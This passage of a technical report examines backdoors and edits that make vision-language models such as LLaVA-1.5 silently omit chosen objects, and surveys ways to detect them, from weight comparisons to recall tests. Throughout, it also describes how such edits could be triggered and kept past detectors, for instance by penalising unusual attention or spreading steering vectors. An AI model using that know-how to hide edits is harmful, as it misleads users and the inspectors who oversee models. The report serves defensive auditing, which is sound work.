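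| Distribute the edit with the model | Nullu stores a projection in the weights, and Briglia and colleagues put a steering vector in the code | that an edit which hides a chosen object works equally well in this form |
| Activate the edit on cue | words activated a steering vector, and words or patterns activated learned replacements | that a trigger can activate the suppression of one object |
| Hide an object only when the trigger is present | BadDet and DETOUR did this in object detectors | that it works in a vision-language model |
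| Avoid notice in use | backdoored models scored almost normally on general questions | that users and operators would overlook the omissions |

The inference about distribution is the safest, because a fixed projection can be built into the weights of LLaVA-1.5's connector. The inference about activation by a word is also fairly safe, because checking the text for a word does not depend on what the model does next. The inference about a trigger in the scene is more doubtful, because the model has to recognize the trigger under changing conditions, and small patches performed poorly in vision-language models unless the attacker altered more of the training data.

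The least certain part is how convincingly a backdoor would conceal an object. The edits that removed real objects most often, Bhattacharjee's and SAUCE, also damaged the rest of the description. A backdoor would confine that damage to pictures containing its trigger, so ordinary tests would not reveal it, but the descriptions of those pictures would be no more convincing.

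## Methods for detecting an edited model

Someone who downloads a copy of LLaVA-1.5 from an unfamiliar publisher may want to check whether it has been edited to miss a certain kind of object. How much they can find out depends on whether they have the original model, the suspect weights alone, the code, a running copy, or only the ability to ask the model questions. Researchers developed most of the available methods for text-only models or for backdoors that insert something into the answer, so the published success rates are only indirect evidence of how well these methods detect edits that make a model miss objects.

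### With the original model

A byte-by-byte comparison of the two weight files shows whether anything differs. But a difference isn't suspicious in itself, because people constantly retrain open models. By July 2025 they had published more than 3,000 retrained versions of the text model Llama-2 7B alone, according to Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*. Their method tries to find out what the retraining changed. For a given weight matrix, they compute

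ΔW = W(new) − W(original)

and apply singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into a sum of simple terms. Each term has a size and an output direction, and the largest terms show where the retraining changed the matrix's output most. They keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, the last one in the attention step and the last one in the small network that follows it.

The method then monitors the model in use. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with hidden states from ordinary conversations. An input outside the range for any direction triggers an alert, and the range then widens to include it, so false alarms become rarer over time. If n inputs come from the same source, the newest has a 2/n chance of setting a record high or low on a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n.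 A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to about 1% after 250,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on three text models that other researchers had retrained to forget a topic or suppress harmful answers:

| Target of the retraining | Responses on the target topic flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
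| harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The method also flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight of nine tests on backdoored text models and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms below 1%. But it cannot reveal a backdoor before someone uses the trigger, because it relies on the hidden states that the trigger produces.

A projection stored in the weights should be easier to read than retraining. Nullu replaces a matrix W with (I − V Vᵀ) W, so the difference is

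ΔW = −V Vᵀ W

Every output of this matrix is a combination of the columns of V, which are the directions that Nullu erases. The decomposition therefore has at most four non-zero terms in each edited layer of LLaVA-1.5, and their output directions span the same space as the erased ones. An inspector could pass these directions through the model's output matrix to see whether they produce words such as "background" and "nearby", as Nullu's do, or the name of an object. This method follows from the algebra, but no one appears to have tried it for detection. Later retraining would mix other changes into ΔW, and an edit made by hooks or code would leave ΔW at zero.

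The closest published test on removed visual concepts was done on image generators. Shi, Wei and colleagues examined six erasure methods and 13 concepts, including cats, bicycles and the style of Monet, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026). They gave the original and edited generators pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog". Using a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original generator, they broke the hidden states of both generators into features and found those that distinguished cats from dogs less after the edit than before. They then added the original values of a few dozen such features to the edited generator's hidden states to see whether the concept would return.

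After erasure with UCE, a widely used method, cats returned in 76% of images and fire hydrants in 92%, but Monet's style never returned. Across all the tests, random features of the same size restored the concept in at most 14% of images, apart from one case of 44%. The success rates are somewhat inflated because each is the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene.

For this audit, the inspector needs full access to both models and must already know which concept to test. The audit also can't show how much information the edit left behind, because the added values come from the original generator and may themselves supply the missing concept, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

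### With only the edited weights

If the original model is unavailable, an inspector can look for marks that an edit leaves in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied edits that change a single fact in a text model, such as the name of Germany's chancellor. Most of their tests used ROME, which adds a matrix with only one output direction to an existing weight matrix.

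One method traces an edit by feeding the model five meaningless tokens and training one of its layers to output the answer the edit inserted. After training on 600 edited matrices, the tracing method identified the inserted answer for 88.5% to 99.7% of new edits, depending on the model and the editing method. It still succeeded in at least 85% of cases for kinds of fact that were not in the training data. It can examine a suspect matrix without the original, but someone who has the original must train it first, because the training examples were edits of that original.

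Removing the largest terms from the edited matrix's singular value decomposition can reverse an edit, since the inserted fact tends to dominate those terms. This restored the original answer in 94.5% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. These figures cover only edited matrices, so they don't measure false alarms.

A projection leaves the opposite kind of mark. If someone has fully erased the direction d from a matrix's output, then

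dᵀ W′ = dᵀ (I − d dᵀ) W = 0

After a full erasure, the matrix can no longer produce any output along d, so its decomposition contains a term of size zero whose output direction is d. Trained matrices do not normally have such a gap, so an inspector should be able to find a full erasure in LLaVA's connector, and identify its direction, without seeing the original. Other strengths do not leave this mark. At a = 3.5, for example, dᵀ W′ equals −2.5 dᵀ W, which looks ordinary. Removing the largest terms wouldn't reverse a projection, because a projection removes something instead of adding it. These predictions come from the algebra, not from a published test.

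*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to detect edited facts using only the released model. A tokenizer always splits the same text into the same tokens, and many edits work best for that split. When the researchers split the same question differently, 38.6% of the alternatives bypassed the edit and brought back the old answer. Their method searches for such splits and compares the answers. Across five text models and six ways of editing or unlearning, it detected changed facts with an F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, of 84.2%. The inspector needs the weights and hidden states, and has to ask about the right fact. In LLaVA, splitting the question differently cannot change the image tokens, so it would not restore an object that an edit had removed from them.

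An AI agent can also look for damage without knowing what kind to expect. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) took models that classify, outline or locate objects and planted faults of the kind that can occur when people move a model between systems, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights, some labelled images and a limited number of test runs. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone, although so small a sample is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 13%.

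The agent was less reliable with small faults. On one type of model, it reported no fault when a fault lowered accuracy by only one to three points, unless it also received normal activation statistics for each layer. Losing a single category of object can lower an average score by even less, so such an agent might well overlook the loss.

### With the code

Checking a model's weights cannot reveal an edit to the code that runs it. Briglia and colleagues tested whether people could find their steering backdoor by reading the code. They recruited 14 machine learning practitioners, ten of them PhD students, and showed each of them a clean and a backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and for an older model, BLIP. The participants had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and ten chose it for BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern.

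The researchers then warned the participants about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in the Qwen3-VL file, and nobody found the one in the BLIP file. Several participants marked harmless code as suspicious.

Five minutes is very little time for a security review, so the study doesn't show that careful experts would fail. But the participants received the right files, while a real inspector would have to find them among many others. The backdoor took up only 1% to 1.5% of each file. Someone who has the official code has a much easier task, because a standard program can list every line that differs. This comparison is impossible for a new model whose only published code is the suspect version.

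Checking a model's files will not reveal a separate program that changes the hidden states while the model runs. Bhattacharjee warns that a compromised server component or an untrusted add-on could alter the vectors passing from the image encoder to the language model, using only stored statistics about a concept. Bhattacharjee proposes protecting those vectors from tampering. An inspector could also run the official model elsewhere on the same picture and compare the hidden states layer by layer. The first layer at which they differ by more than rounding error would show where the edit acts. The inspector has to record the suspect model's hidden states independently, since a compromised server could supply false ones.

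### With a running model

Briglia and colleagues' defence monitors a model's hidden states, although they describe it as an audit of the model's executable logic. For each input, it measures how similar the hidden states of consecutive layers are. An outlier detector learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that deviate from it. For a backdoor that makes Qwen3-VL refuse requests, the defence flagged all 500 triggered inputs and 2.6% of clean ones. For one that changes which images BLIP retrieves, it flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.93% of clean ones. It also identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases.

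This detector would probably miss a permanent edit because it learns what is normal from the suspect model itself, where even the clean examples already include the edit's effects. Briglia and colleagues add that an attacker could spread a steering vector over several layers to make each change smaller.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, try to identify a backdoored vision-language model without activating the backdoor. They examine how the last token of the prompt divides its attention among the image tokens in the first layer of the language model. After rescaling the attention shares p so that they add up to 1, they compute

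H = 1 − Σ p²

which is near 1 when attention is spread over many patches and 0 when it all goes to one. They also average over attention heads and generated words. The method needs the suspect's weights, the official version of the model and 200 ordinary photographs. It reports a backdoor if the suspect's scores differ clearly from the official model's.

The researchers tested EntropyScan on 96 backdoored models and 96 that they had retrained in the same way on clean data, all based on LLaVA-1.5 or Otter. It found 97.3% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The paper reports an average F1 score of 98.5%. Its F1 scores appear to be simple averages of precision and recall, because a rival method that found no backdoors in one test still received 0.5. At such high values, the usual formula gives nearly the same result.

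Most of these backdoors insert a fixed sentence, bypass safety rules or make the model write persuasive falsehoods. The most relevant type makes a model misidentify what is in an image, for example by confusing Joe Biden with Donald Trump. EntropyScan detected 87.5% of the backdoors of this type, its lowest rate.

An attacker who knows about the detection method can weaken it. Ge and colleagues trained a backdoor with a penalty for unusual attention, and the detection score fell from 0.906 to 0.813, still just above the alarm threshold of 0.8. The backdoor worked in 70.3% of cases, down from 80.9%.

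EntropyScan would probably also miss many hallucination edits. Nullu changes LLaVA's layers 16 to 32 and ProjectAway edits layer 19, so attention in the first layer stays unchanged until the model generates different words. An edit to the connector would be easier to detect because it changes the image tokens before they reach the first layer.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks individual pictures instead of models, and needs only the image encoder and the picture. It covers more and more of the picture at random and records how the encoder's output changes. For a clean picture, the output changes gradually. If a trigger dominates the encoder, the output hardly changes until the trigger stops working, then jumps. The method flags any picture whose outputs fall into more than one cluster.

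One of the backdoors used to test BackdoorIDS was BadVision, which Liu and Zhang (2025) introduced in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. A faint pattern over the whole image makes the encoder produce nearly the same output as it would for a picture the attacker chose. BackdoorIDS flagged 97% of the triggered pictures, but also 23.78% of the clean ones. In the test, 5% of the pictures contained a trigger, so 1,000 pictures would produce about 48 correct alerts and 226 false ones. In the other four tests, BackdoorIDS detected 83% to 96% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones.

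Liu and Zhang also tested BadVision against DECREE, a scanner that needs the encoder's weights and looks for the backdoor directly. DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder give similar outputs for many different pictures, and reports a backdoor if the pattern's size is less than 0.1 of the maximum possible. For two encoders with BadVision, the sizes were 0.220 and 0.498, so DECREE missed both, although it detected an older attack on the same encoders. BadVision trains the encoder to respond to the attacker's pattern and ignore similar ones.

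Both BackdoorIDS and DECREE depend on a trigger that controls most of the encoder's output. A trigger that removed only a bicycle from a street scene would change the output much less, and might not produce the jump that BackdoorIDS detects or the similar outputs that DECREE detects. SAUCE has no separate trigger for either method to find.

A scanner can also flag a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for hidden triggers in the text encoders of CLIP and similar models, using only the suspect model's weights. Their method achieved an F1 score of 89.9% on 3,600 backdoored and cleanly retrained models. But they also found features in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them, and they needed an extra test to separate these from real backdoors. The scanner does not apply directly to LLaVA,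 which uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder.

### Models trained to notice steering

Another approach is to train the model itself to report interference. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven text models to report whether a steering vector had been added to their hidden states and what concept it stood for. They used vectors for 500 concepts in training, then tested the models on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, compared with 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models raised a false alarm on unmodified inputs, but the weakest detected only 43.3% of the vectors.

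The researchers used vectors to steer five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and this worked more often on all five after detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on a mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%, although a slightly weaker version of the same change kept the detection rate and raised accuracy to 33.2%.

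The models mostly detected vectors that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. Gemma detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Nullu and CIPHER find their directions with a closely related calculation, so a model trained this way might not detect their edits. Both methods also remove something from the hidden states, and nobody has tested whether a model can learn to detect that. This defence requires training the model before the attack and preventing an attacker from replacing the trained version.

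### With questions alone

An inspector who can only send pictures and questions to a model can still measure its recall for each kind of object. They collect photographs that contain a bicycle, ask the suspect model and a reference model to describe them, and count how often each model mentions the bicycle. They then repeat this for every other category of interest, such as dogs and cars. Yes/no questions also help, because a model may leave out a bicycle to keep its description short. The best reference is the official version of the same model, because with any other model, ordinary differences in quality could look like an edit.

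Suppose the reference reports 90% of bicycles and the suspect only 60%. The number of photographs per model needed to detect this difference is about

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.9 − 0.6)² ≈ 31.5

or 32 after rounding up. The 0.75 is the average of the two rates. The factor 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Smaller falls require far more pictures. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 per model.

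The inspector can give both models the same photographs and compare their answers on each one. In the best case, where the edit removes bicycles from the model's answers and never adds any, 25 photographs are enough to detect the fall to 60%.

Testing many categories increases the number of false alarms. With 80 categories and a 5% false-alarm limit for each, an inspector should expect four alarms even if the models are identical. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5% overall, the limit for each category must be 80 times stricter. The inspector then needs 74 photographs per category instead of 32, or 5,920 in total, which is still feasible for an open model. However, the inspector can detect only edits that affect categories on the list.

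This test fails if the edit depends on a trigger that the photographs don't contain, such as the sticker in the backdoor example, because both models then report 90% of the bicycles. Even if one photograph in 1,000 showed the sticker, recall would fall only from 90% to 89.91%, and detecting that drop would take about 1.75 million photographs of bicycles per model. A company that hosts a model could also turn the edit off for anyone who seems to be testing the model.

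### A proposal: compare probes around a suspected layer

If the questions reveal a blind spot, probes could show where it arises and whether the information is lost. The procedure below is a proposal, because no one appears to have published such a test on an edited vision-language model.

The inspector collects hidden states just before and just after the suspected layer, for photographs with and without dogs. They train one probe on the earlier states and apply it unchanged to the later ones. They also train a new probe on the later states. The combination of results would distinguish several kinds of edit, provided that the earlier probe mainly reads the direction that the edit changes:

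| Edit at the layer | Earlier probe, applied after the edit | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| none | ranks dog pictures above the others | works |
| same vector added to every state | same ranking, but all scores shift | works |
| full projection (a = 1) | near chance | near chance if linear and the edit removed the whole difference between averages |
| projection at a = 3.5 | ranking reversed | works |

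Ordinary layers also change the hidden states, so the inspector should run the same comparison on the official model and on categories that the suspect model still reports. If both probes fail for dogs but work for bicycles, the edit has probably removed information about dogs. If the new probe works but the model still doesn't mention the dog, the information is present and the model is failing to report it. The inspector should test the question's tokens as well as the image tokens.

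*MissingBench-Verified* shows that a similar comparison is practical. The researchers trained a probe at every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B to recognize photographs with an essential part of an object removed. They compared these probes with the model's immediate answer, which separated altered from original pictures with a score of 0.817, where 0.5 is guessing. When the model reasoned first, it reported the part as missing in only 29.4% of the altered pictures. The researchers altered the pictures, not the model, so the results don't show how well probes would detect an edit to the model.

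### Telling a hallucination remedy from concealment

No one appears to have tested any of these detectors on a vision-language model edited to miss one kind of object. No one has published a test of whether they can distinguish a harmless edit that reduces hallucinations from a malicious edit, either. The clean models in the EntropyScan study had gone through ordinary retraining, and none contained a hallucination remedy.

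The most reliable check is to reproduce the edit. If a publisher says that a model contains the Nullu edit and releases the data and settings, an inspector with the official weights can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published model. Any difference beyond rounding error needs another explanation.

Without such disclosure, the edit's effects give some clues to its purpose. A hallucination remedy should reduce false reports, so the inspector should also count how often each model reports an object that is absent. If recall for bicycles has fallen by 30 points but the original model almost never falsely reported bicycles, the edit has little value as a remedy. The edit's trigger is another clue. DARES intervenes when the model's attention drifts away from the image, and that drift is plausibly connected to hallucination, unlike the presence of a particular sticker or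 customer.

These clues can lead to false alarms and missed attacks. DARES lowered Qwen2.5-VL's coverage by 8.4 points, although its developers only wanted to reduce hallucination. A malicious publisher could add one extra direction to a real hallucination fix, so that the model makes fewer false reports as promised but also stops reporting one kind of real object. Even a clearly targeted edit doesn't reveal its purpose. If a model no longer reports faces, its publisher may want to protect privacy or to hide someone from a camera, and the weights could be identical in both cases.
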